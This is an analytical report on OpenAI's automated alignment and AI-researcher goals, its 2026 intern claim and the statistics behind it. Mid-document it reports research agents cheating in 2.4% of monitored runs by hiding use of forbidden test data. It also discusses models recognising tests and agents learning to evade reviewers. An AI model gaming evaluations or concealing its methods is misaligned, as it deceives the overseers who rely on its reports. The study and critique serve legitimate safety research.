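It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording was vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A share of 1% to 2% in the first year would fit the last of these, although a company that planned to provide most of the computing power later could still have granted some of the small requests. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which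 it expected many teams to help solve, so it could have argued that alignment work elsewhere in the company counted towards the total.

The pledge was also for a fixed amount, since it covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. Leike called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But if OpenAI's computing power has since grown tenfold, that amount would now be only 2% of the total. By late 2026 the company may well be using more than that for alignment. The budget is nearly impossible for outsiders to check without OpenAI's internal figures, though it had looked like the easiest part of the commitment to verify.

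Altman and Brockman answered Leike on X. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model and called for "harmony of safety and capabilities". As Kahn described it, they put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories of how to make far more powerful ones safe. This is a large change from the original plan. Tests on the next model may reveal little about a system that can tell when it is being tested, and the team existed largely to work on problems like that.

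Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would not be cloistered. This reasoning has some merit, because a safety researcher who works beside the people training the next model can get them to change it, while a separate team may only write papers about it. But a separate team with its own budget is harder to overrule when chips are scarce. The Superalignment team had the disadvantages of both arrangements, because it was separate in name but had to ask for its chips like everyone else.

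### What automated alignment research had achieved by late 2026

OpenAI still has researchers working on alignment, although the team no longer exists. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a group that studies how to supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems. The group also builds tools that OpenAI already uses, including ones that review code and monitor the actions of its coding agent, Codex.

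AI-assisted evaluation has advanced further than any other part of the 2023 method. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that when developers train a model to follow a written set of principles, an AI usually does the grading. He was much less positive about generalization, writing that there was no satisfactory theory of it and that researchers seemed unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

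He also restated the 2023 goal in a weaker form. His essay lists "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the uses of the automated AI researcher, but includes no target year for solving that problem. Ten months before the original deadline, he considered alignment unsolved at every laboratory, so OpenAI will almost certainly miss that deadline unless progress speeds up enormously.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This comes closer to the 2023 test of success than anything OpenAI could publish by itself, because the assessors can see evidence that the wider community can't. However, they are assessing 2026 models, and a favourable report on those would be only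 modest evidence about superintelligence.

The most detailed test of automated alignment research is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. It comes from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Leike went to work after leaving OpenAI. Kirchner had earlier worked on the weak-to-strong paper. The three gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

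Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. Each test score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% scored one half. The program then took the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. It also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

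The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on safety tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents trained against only one safety test, the improvement didn't generalise, so these results depend on people having built several good tests for each problem.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of chips, compared with $150 for a researcher.

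This comparison favors the agents, as the authors acknowledge. The human researchers had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents could test and improve theirs. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved safety while leaving the model's general ability intact. The researchers might have noticed and fixed the damage after a single trial run.

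More surprisingly, 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. If that holds up elsewhere, people may soon contribute more by designing tests than by suggesting solutions. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 monitored runs, for example by hiding that they had used forbidden test data. A safety researcher who faked results that often would be fired, but here the monitors caught the cheating and the authors excluded it.

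The study also appeared under the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It covered problems with public tests and left out those that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight, which was the first item in the Superalignment plan. The agents of 2026 are already useful for reducing bad behaviour that people know how to measure, but the 2023 goal was mostly about behaviour that people can't measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment that came closer to the 2023 goal, in which Claude looked for better ways to train strong models with weak teachers.

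Bowkis and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the remaining work could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They point out that much of alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding whether ten reassuring experiments add up to a good case for releasing a model.

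They mainly worry that if developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve, the agents will stop making the mistakes reviewers catch and keep making the ones reviewers miss. Those mistakes may also differ from human ones, which would make reviewers' experience less useful for finding them, and some AI arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate at all. A second opinion is useful in human research because different people tend to make different errors, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake and then confirm each other's work. Developers could end up with a convincing safety case for a dangerous system.

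This is a strong objection to relying on automated researchers for the final judgement, but a much weaker objection to using them at all. Researchers could automate the measurable work first and spend the time saved on the work that is hard to measure. That could succeed if the hard-to-measure part is small enough, or if better measurements make it smaller, but nobody yet knows whether either is true.

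### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher to do alignment research. The one it now wants by March 2028 is meant to do AI research in general, including alignment and making models more capable.

Leike said in 2023 that Superalignment was not trying to build a system that was good at machine learning research, because he didn't think this would particularly help alignment relative to everything else. He expected OpenAI or someone else to build such systems anyway, and saw his team's job as making them trustworthy enough to use. By late 2025, OpenAI had made building such a system a company target.

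OpenAI originally aimed to solve the core problems of alignment by July 2027, eight months before its target date for an automated AI researcher. It now plans to build the automated researcher first and use it to work on those problems.

Pachocki joins the two because, he says, progress in alignment has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models safer and made the first AI assistants useful. Reasoning models work through a problem in written steps before answering, and researchers can read those steps for signs of bad intentions. Researchers could hardly have invented this monitoring before such models existed. On this view, a laboratory that held back its general research would also hold back its alignment research. Pachocki adds that OpenAI has to pursue automated research to stay at the frontier, which is more a commercial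 and strategic reason than a safety one.

His examples show that the two kinds of research help each other, but not that they do so equally. Automated research speeds up fastest where a computer can check the answer, and it is much easier to check whether a new model writes better code than whether it would stay honest when nobody was watching. Pachocki himself notes that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others. If an automated researcher made capability research ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast, an alignment problem that would have taken three years would take one. But in that year the models would advance as far as they otherwise would have in ten, so alignment research would fall further behind.

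OpenAI could make up some of the difference by giving alignment a larger share of the automated researcher's time. It tried to guarantee something like this in 2023, but the guarantee failed within a year, when alignment researchers had to compete with other teams for chips. The same competition will determine what an automated researcher works on, unless OpenAI sets alignment's share in advance and lets outsiders check it, or is willing to slow its capability research when alignment falls behind.

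## The 2025 targets for an automated research intern and researcher

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Pachocki and Altman announced that OpenAI was working towards an automated researcher, and gave dates for it. It was to be more general than the automated alignment researcher that an earlier OpenAI team had set out to build. The company had disbanded that team 17 months before.

### What Pachocki and Altman said

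Pachocki started from the length of the tasks that AI models could do, which he put at about five hours of a person's work. He expected this to keep growing fast, partly because models could spend far more time thinking. He said people should be willing to use entire data centres for a problem as important as a scientific breakthrough.

He then took the "somewhat unusual step" of sharing internal goals. By September 2026, OpenAI planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a large amount of computing power. By March 2028, it wanted a system capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects", along with a "fully automated AI researcher". Those two phrases may describe the same system, and Altman spoke as if they did, or the second may mean a system that does more than deliver projects, such as choosing them.

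Pachocki thought the intern was "actually quite close". He warned that the dates might be wrong, but said OpenAI planned its work around them. This makes them more informative than dates invented for an audience, because a company that assigns people and chips by a schedule is worse off if the schedule is wrong.

Altman repeated both targets more loosely a few minutes later. He thought it plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" and then "a legitimate AI researcher". But he added, without saying which goals he meant, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before".

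He was more confident about the first date when a viewer asked how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones. He said that OpenAI develops many improvements separately and can predict fairly well how they will work together. It already had many of the pieces, he said, which gave it "a realistic shot at a tremendously important step forward in capability" by September 2026. Neither man gave similar support for the March 2028 date, beyond expecting models to keep taking on longer tasks.

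These quotations come from a machine transcript with some obvious errors, such as "expanding" computing power where Pachocki almost certainly said "expending". But press reports confirm the main points. Harvey (2025) quoted the phrase "legitimate AI researcher" three days later in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, and The Information gave the same two dates.

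In a written summary of the livestream, Altman added that the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. He also gave the warning more bluntly, writing, "We may totally fail at this goal". Some later accounts omitted the warning. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* repeated the GPU figure but called the target a promise. It also predicted that the intern would make small scientific discoveries. Altman had mentioned such discoveries separately, as something the models of 2026 might plausibly begin to make.

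At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 200,000 GPUs would cost about $9.6 million a day, so this intern has little in common with a human one. Altman could have meant a single system that uses a great deal of computation on a few problems, or thousands of copies that each do a small job for a different researcher. A single system would be the greater scientific achievement, but thousands of copies might be more useful to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI didn't say how many chips the intern used when it declared the target met in September 2026, so outsiders can't check this part of the target.

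### Why Altman preferred a researcher to AGI

Altman explained his preference when a viewer asked when AGI would happen, but Pachocki answered first. He said that people at OpenAI had once imagined AGI as a single point at which all the problems would be solved, but had since found progress to be more continuous. Chess, Go, natural language and mathematics had each looked like the obvious milestone, but reaching one indicated only roughly how many years remained. He now pictured intelligence as a curve, perhaps with many dimensions, on which machines had already passed people in some respects.

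If that is right, AGI has no exact arrival date, just as there is no exact day on which a growing town becomes a city. Altman concluded that it was "much more useful" to aim for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and "define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

This is a good argument for having a target. OpenAI can define what it is trying to build without anyone's agreement, but it can't settle by itself the meaning of "AGI", a term in general use. The target is also closer to what people most need to know, because a system that can do AI research could change the speed of all later progress, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

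The target is easier to define than AGI, although "researcher", like "generally intelligent", is a matter of degree, covering everyone from a first-year doctoral student to someone who founds a new field. But outsiders would have a harder time seeing whether OpenAI had reached the target. AGI in the Charter's sense would be hard to hide, because if AI outperformed people at most economically valuable work, businesses would buy it and the effects would show up in wages and employment. An automated AI researcher could work in OpenAI's data centres for a year, and outsiders who saw better models at the end of it couldn't easily tell whether to credit the researcher or a bigger budget.

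Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI set the intern target, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That is mostly fair, but OpenAI didn't make up the whole standard after seeing the results. Pachocki had given the most demanding part of the definition, tasks of a few days, six months before the deadline.

In October 2025, Pachocki described interns that would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. The September 2026 definition leaves out this speedup and covers only the tasks the system can do. A system could therefore meet the definition and still save little time, if researchers had to spend days checking its output. In the post that gave the definition, OpenAI did write that agents were speeding up research, but it offered this as an impression that many of its staff shared and that was consistent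 with its data.

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, remarked on the day of that post that recursive self-improvement looked like OpenAI's "new AGI". The comparison is a little unkind, because a loop in which AI improves AI is a more definite idea than general intelligence. But Altman and Brockman came to use "AGI" so loosely that a date for it meant little, and nothing yet prevents them from using "automated researcher" just as loosely as March 2028 approaches.

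### What separates an intern from a researcher

Pachocki gave his fullest answer in a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that the project had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years and combined OpenAI's work on reasoning, agents and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). This supports Pachocki's statement that the company organised its work around the dates.

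In the interview, Pachocki described the intern as a system to which people can delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". The system planned for 2028 would run for much longer and need less guidance. He thought OpenAI was getting close to "models capable of working indefinitely in a coherent way just like people do", and would eventually have "a whole research lab in a data center". He regarded Codex as a very early version. Heaven added that the 2028 system would consist of many agents, so no single model would have to do everything a good scientist does.

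The difference in length matters because a year-long project is more than a hundred three-day tasks in a row. Somebody has to decide what the tasks are, and the results of the tenth may make the other ninety pointless. A person makes those decisions for an intern, but an automated researcher would have to make most of them itself and remember months later why it gave up on an idea. This may be why Pachocki was interested in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after its original training. In a podcast that month, quoted in a profile beside the transcript of OpenAI's livestream, he called it "the thing that we're building".

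The size of the step depends on what Pachocki meant by "larger research projects". Suppose "a few days" is 24 working hours. If a larger project takes one person a month (about 160 hours), the length of task that AI can handle must grow almost sevenfold between September 2026 and March 2028, doubling about every six and a half months. If it takes one person six months (about 1,000 hours), the length must grow about fortyfold, doubling about every three and a half months. Both readings fit Pachocki's words, but the second requires progress about twice as fast, and OpenAI achieving it would be much more surprising.

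Doug Downey, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI who has no connection with OpenAI, told Heaven that the success of coding agents had caused much of the excitement about automated science. He asked whether the same could be done outside coding. Programs usually come with tests that show whether they work, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds, but no such test tells a researcher whether a line of work is worth another three months. This objection is weaker for an automated AI researcher than for an automated biologist, because a lot of AI research is coding.

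Journalists have filled in the missing details differently. The Information described the 2028 system as having a full researcher's level of skill, while Kahn wrote that it could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. A system could have either skill or independence without the other. It might write excellent code and proofs but need someone to restart it every day, or it might work alone for months but produce mediocre papers.

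Kahn's version seems to conflict with Pachocki's comment to Heaven that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals", but the two are compatible if people set the broad goal and the system chooses the narrower questions. For example, someone at OpenAI might ask for a cheaper way to train models, and the system might decide to study whether the early stages of training waste computing power.

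### How the wording of the 2028 target changed

OpenAI and its leaders have described what they expect in 2028 in several ways.

| Date | Source | Description | Compared with Pachocki's wording in the livestream |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pachocki, in the livestream by OpenAI | Autonomously delivers larger research projects | (Starting point) |
| October 2025 | Altman, in the livestream by OpenAI | "a true automated AI researcher" | Probably the same |
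| March 2026 | Heaven, reporting OpenAI's plan | Many agents, tackling problems too large or complex for people | Stronger, and covers more subjects |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | AI may do "a significant fraction of our research" alongside staff | Weaker |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment | Possibly the same, possibly weaker |

The table omits a statement from November 2025 because it was about the systems of that time. OpenAI wrote that AI able to solve very hard problems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". The contrast with 20% suggests that OpenAI meant "most of the way" rather than a measured 80%. Readers could infer little about the time remaining even from an exact 80%, and the same is true of the company's later claim to be 80% of the way to AGI.

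Heaven's article describes the target most ambitiously. A system that solves problems too complex for people would surpass the researchers it replaced, and might count as superintelligence in Pachocki's sense. It would also work on mathematics, physics, biology and even business and policy. Heaven uses "AI researcher" to mean an AI that does research on any subject, while OpenAI's September 2026 post uses it to mean something that does research on AI. In his essay of the same day, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research in particular, but gave this a lower priority because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research were more urgent. The narrower scope probably makes the target easier to reach, but it concentrates the effort on the kind of research most likely to speed up AI itself.

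OpenAI weakened the target most in June 2026. Altman and Pachocki's plan for the company kept the automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and defined it as a system that can "accelerate and increasingly automate the research process". But the plan no longer set March 2028 as the target date for that goal. It instead stated an "internal belief" that by then AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with its own researchers.

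The word "may" makes the statement only a possibility, and "a significant fraction" could mean 20% or 80%. Altman and Pachocki also didn't say what it was a fraction of. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Counted by running time alone, agents were doing 3.1 of every 4.1 days of work, or about 76%, so by that measure the belief had come true 19 months early. The fraction would have been very different if they meant a fraction of the ideas that end up in OpenAI's models.

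The June wording also measures something different from the original October target. AI could do half of the work at OpenAI by writing code and monitoring experiments on every project, without completing a single project on its own. The June belief would then be true, but OpenAI would have missed its October target. If AI instead completed a few large projects by itself while people did 95% of the company's research, OpenAI would have met the target, but the June belief would be false. In March 2028, OpenAI could cite whichever measure was more flattering, so it matters that outsiders assess them separately.

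In September 2026, OpenAI returned to a definite target, writing that it was making strong progress towards "creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". The target now included human supervision. This may be only a change of phrasing, since a doctoral student's thesis is still the student's own work even though it is supervised. OpenAI described the intern as working under human "direction", so it may have chosen "supervision" to suggest looser control. But supervision can range from approving every experiment to reading a draft twice a year, and OpenAI hasn't said how close it expects the supervision to be.

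OpenAI has good reason to talk more about supervision even if it expects just as much from the system. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research was to do it in a way that keeps people involved. Both statements concern how OpenAI should use such a system, and neither implies that the system will be less able to work alone. Counting how often supervisors have to intervene would show how well it can.

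On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which measures how much coding agents speed up its research and where they remain weak. The summary in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) does not mention March 2028, so September's wording is the best one to judge the company against.

The November findings suggest that the agents of late 2026 had only begun to do a researcher's job, if that job includes having good ideas. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgement. The staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's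 view that "humans are still central to AI development".

### Criteria for March 2028

OpenAI has published no test for the automated researcher, but its descriptions from October 2025 and September 2026 are specific enough to build one.

| OpenAI's wording | Met | Partly met | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "larger research projects" | Projects that would take a skilled researcher a month or more | Projects of one to four weeks | Tasks of a few days, as for the intern |
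| "autonomously delivering" | People set the goal, check for safety and review the result | People also redesign experiments or rescue the project midway | People direct the work task by task |
| "further progress on deep learning and alignment" | OpenAI puts results to use in both fields | OpenAI puts results to use in one field | OpenAI puts no results to use |

OpenAI will have met the target if a system satisfies the "met" column in all three rows by 31 March 2028, and missed it if the system falls into the last column in any row. Any other result is a partial success. For example, if AI did half of OpenAI's research but people still had to rescue every large project, OpenAI would have partly met the target, even though the June belief had come true.

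The one-month threshold is a judgement, since OpenAI has never given a number. A month is several times longer than the intern's tasks, and long enough for early results to change what a researcher should do next. Someone who takes "larger" to mean six months will want a stricter test, and could reasonably argue that a good human intern can do a one-month project in a summer.

For the second row, OpenAI already has a way to describe how people and agents divide the work. In September 2026 it sorted its agents' work into six phases developed by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building the code and data, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the findings. A supervised researcher could leave the first phase largely to people and still count as one, but it would have to carry a project through the other five. High-level planning was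 then only a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote, so progress in design will be a better sign that the target is near than more code.

One impressive project wouldn't be enough evidence, because OpenAI might have picked it from many failures. OpenAI would need to publish every large project it gave the system over several months, with the number that succeeded, how often people stepped in and what each project cost. A success rate above one half would be a reasonable standard for "delivering". The four organisations that OpenAI invited to assess its models from inside the company could check this list without making trade secrets public. If OpenAI announces success without releasing this kind of evidence, outsiders won't know whether it met the target.

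OpenAI can still replace these criteria with better ones. Six months before the intern target was due, Pachocki said what he was looking for in an intern. The same notice for the researcher target would fall in September 2027. By then, OpenAI should specify the project length and how much human help it will allow, preferably before it knows whether its own system will pass.

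## OpenAI's own measurements behind the September 2026 claim

OpenAI never published a test for the research intern, so it had no score to announce at the deadline. On 6 September 2026 it declared the target met "according to our measurements" and published statistics on how its researchers use coding agents. Most of these measure how long agents run, what their use would cost, or how much coding and experimentation happens around them. Only the success rates bear directly on whether agents can do an intern's job, which OpenAI defines as including tasks that take a few days.

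### Running time and cost

The figure that attracted the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, which OpenAI calculated by comparing the total running time of its research organisation's agents with the time its people worked. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked, so the ratio at least tripled in under three months.

An average of 3.1 agent-workdays per eight-hour human day equals 24.8 hours of running time. A researcher could roughly reach that by running three agents through the workday or one agent around the clock. Because the figure is an average, a few heavy users may account for much of it. For example, if one researcher ran 22 agent-workdays and nine others ran one each, the average would be 3.1.

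Running time is a poor guide to how much work gets done. An agent that watches a training run for six hours adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours redesigning it. If OpenAI doubled the speed of its agents, they could do the same work in half the time, and the figure would fall. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) pointed out that the number may sound like three additional researchers. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) argued that the data don't support the conclusion that research had become three times faster. Kahn wrote that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each human day, which OpenAI never claimed.

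OpenAI also valued each researcher's use of agents at API prices, the prices it charges outside developers for its models. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000. Such heavy use is some evidence that the agents help, but the dollar figures may overstate their value, because OpenAI presumably runs its models for less than it charges, and researchers who don't pay for a tool may use it even when it is worth little to them.

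Kahn took the tenfold gap between these two researchers as a sign that a few people were comfortable running many agents while most were hesitant. That is probably part of the explanation, but OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and some of those jobs involve much more work that agents can do than others.

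In November, OpenAI updated the figures through October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI reported the new figures.

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |
| Daily use, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
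| Daily use, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The value of the median researcher's use roughly quadrupled in two months, while average running time less than doubled. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that an hour of agent time had become more expensive. OpenAI acknowledged that a switch to costlier models, changes in how the models behave, and changes in the software that runs them could each explain some of the increase. The 90th percentile of use was $23,000 a day, so about a tenth of researchers used more than that, although Udinmwen's article described them as spending "up to" that amount.

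By October, more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. In its September version of this measure, OpenAI counted subagents, which are agents that other agents launch, so someone who makes a single request can appear to be managing several agents.

### Code, experiments and requests for help

OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster. It admitted in an appendix that the amount of code is easy to count but that its relationship to research progress is uncertain. An agent asked to fix a bug might change ten lines or rewrite the whole file, and the rewrite adds more code even if it introduces two new bugs. By November, staff were complaining to OpenAI's interviewers about "AI slop", meaning plentiful but poor output.

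In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. This is a better measure than total experiments, because OpenAI can't raise it just by hiring more people. But the company's computing power also grew significantly over the period, and researchers with twice as many chips would probably run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI reported only that the increase coincided with wider use of Codex.

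It could have separated the two causes by comparing teams that adopted Codex early with teams that adopted it late, while both had similar computing power. Even then, the count would treat all experiments alike. Some of the August experiments may have tested new safeguards after the Hugging Face incident, and a hundred small variations on a weak idea would add more to the count than a single experiment that changed how OpenAI trains its models.

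The most persuasive evidence of this kind is a drop in daily posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Nobody at OpenAI gets credit for asking fewer questions, so researchers had little reason to stop unless they were getting answers elsewhere, most likely from agents. This saves time for both the researcher and the colleague who would have helped. But helping with a broken experiment usually takes minutes or hours, so the decline is weak evidence that agents can do research tasks lasting days.

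### What the agents work on

OpenAI wanted to see what kind of work researchers were handing over to its agents, so it sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. It counted output in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and compared January with August 2026.

In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, agents wrote more in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs for signs of trouble.

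High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text, but token counts understate it. Someone can decide to abandon a project in one sentence, while the project's code may run to 10,000 lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all the planning. OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities is better evidence that people still do the planning.

This would count heavily against a claim to have an automated researcher, but it doesn't count against the intern claim, because nobody expects an intern to choose a laboratory's research programme.

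### How often agents succeed

To calculate success rates, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions with their coding agents. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and counted only those whose outcome it could determine. It dropped any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several of the groups.

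The effect of dropping unclear cases depends on how many there were. If an agent clearly succeeds in 30 sessions out of 100, clearly fails in 30, and the other 40 are unclear, OpenAI's method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The method also relies on one AI to judge the work of others, and the judge might miss the same mistakes they do. OpenAI called its measurement efforts preliminary and wrote that such metrics are complex to develop and validate.

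On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months involved at least one human intervention. (Kahn described these tasks as taking the agents four to eight hours, but an agent might finish one in 20 minutes.) OpenAI concluded that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks.

In November, OpenAI used an updated method to estimate how often agents finished a task with no human intervention at all.

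| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are consistent with what Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, told developers on 29 September. According to Constantin, she said the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help.

Neither group in the table covers tasks of a few days, so any estimate for them is a rough extrapolation. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of work, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to 21%. OpenAI's figure for tasks twice as long was 35%, so either agents cope with length much better than this assumption implies, or researchers hand over long tasks only when they expect an agent to manage. If each further doubling cut the rate by about a quarter,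 as this one did, agents would finish roughly 20% of tasks lasting 16 to 32 hours by themselves.

Success also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% when they wrote code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, which could have a large effect on the overall success rate. For example, if researchers had split their requests evenly between these two types of work, the overall rate would have been 52%. If they had then made monitoring 80% of their requests, it would have risen to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

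The success rate could also rise more slowly than the agents' ability, because researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder problems. OpenAI could settle the direction of the bias by giving each new model the same set of past tasks.

### Why more activity may bring much less progress

OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for agent use, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Agents make 60 days' worth of the work five times as fast and leave the other 40 days' worth unchanged. The 60 days shrink to 12, so the project takes 52 days and the whole is about 1.9 times as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

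overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share unchanged + share automated ÷ speedup of that share)

Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so it could never be more than 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI would gain more by widening the range of work that agents can do. If agents did 80 days' worth of the work five times as fast, the project would take 36 days, making it about 2.8 times as fast.

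The example also illustrates OpenAI's point that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. The unchanged work's share of the schedule rises from 40% to 77%. If that work is mostly waiting for large training runs, better agents won't shorten it much, and the company will need more chips.

Checking the agents' output also takes time, and ten days of it would lengthen the project to 62 days and reduce the speedup to 1.6. But researchers waiting for one project can start another, or move to questions that suit agents better, so a laboratory could gain more than in this calculation. The numbers in the example are invented, and OpenAI's September data don't include real ones.

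A survey in the November report comes closer to an estimate. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Someone indifferent between losing the agents and losing 40% of the team must think that the remaining 60% with agents would do as much as the whole team without them. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The true figure is probably lower, because a team that loses 40% of its members rarely loses 40% of its output, especially if it can choose who leaves. People are also likely to give up more headcount in a hypothetical choice than in a real one.

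The median respondent would give up only 30% of the team's computing power for the same agents. That suggests researchers already find computing power harder to spare than people, which fits OpenAI's expectation that computing power may become a more important limit as other limits ease.

### Whether OpenAI set a pass mark

In October 2025, Pachocki and Altman gave the automated research intern a deadline and a purpose, but did not define what would count as success. Altman told viewers that the intern and the researcher were the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Task length, which Pachocki gave Heaven in March 2026, was the only detail needed for a test that was public before the deadline.

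OpenAI set no success rate in public, and the result depends heavily on it. A system that finishes one in twenty three-day tasks "can" carry out such tasks in the sense that it sometimes succeeds. OpenAI also never specified how much help a person could give. An intervention might be a ten-second reminder to use the newer dataset or three hours of debugging. If the researcher could have done the whole task in six hours, an agent that needs three hours of help saves at most three hours.

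The original purpose, to "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", would have been a good test if OpenAI had decided in advance how to measure the acceleration. For example, it could have randomly assigned a few dozen similar projects to researchers with and without agents and compared how long they took.

In the same September keynote, Altman told developers that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach this goal, and announced, "We now have an AI research intern". But in 2025 he had called it a goal that OpenAI might totally fail to meet. If a company sets many goals and later describes the ones it met as predictions, it looks better at forecasting than it is.

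### Outside reactions

Gear Live objected that OpenAI had graded its own work. It thought the metrics were probably accurate but complained that nobody outside the company could check them. It also argued that faster releases of better models would settle whether AI was speeding up AI research. Such releases would be better evidence than token bills, but they wouldn't settle the question, because OpenAI could also release better models faster by buying more chips.

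Willison saw nothing unusual in the rise in agent use, since working with coding agents took off for nearly everyone in 2026. If he is right, the usage figures reflect changes in programming generally more than OpenAI's progress towards an automated researcher.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the numbers, because it sells the agents they describe. It repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about its business, in a passage on how more capable models make more work worth paying for.

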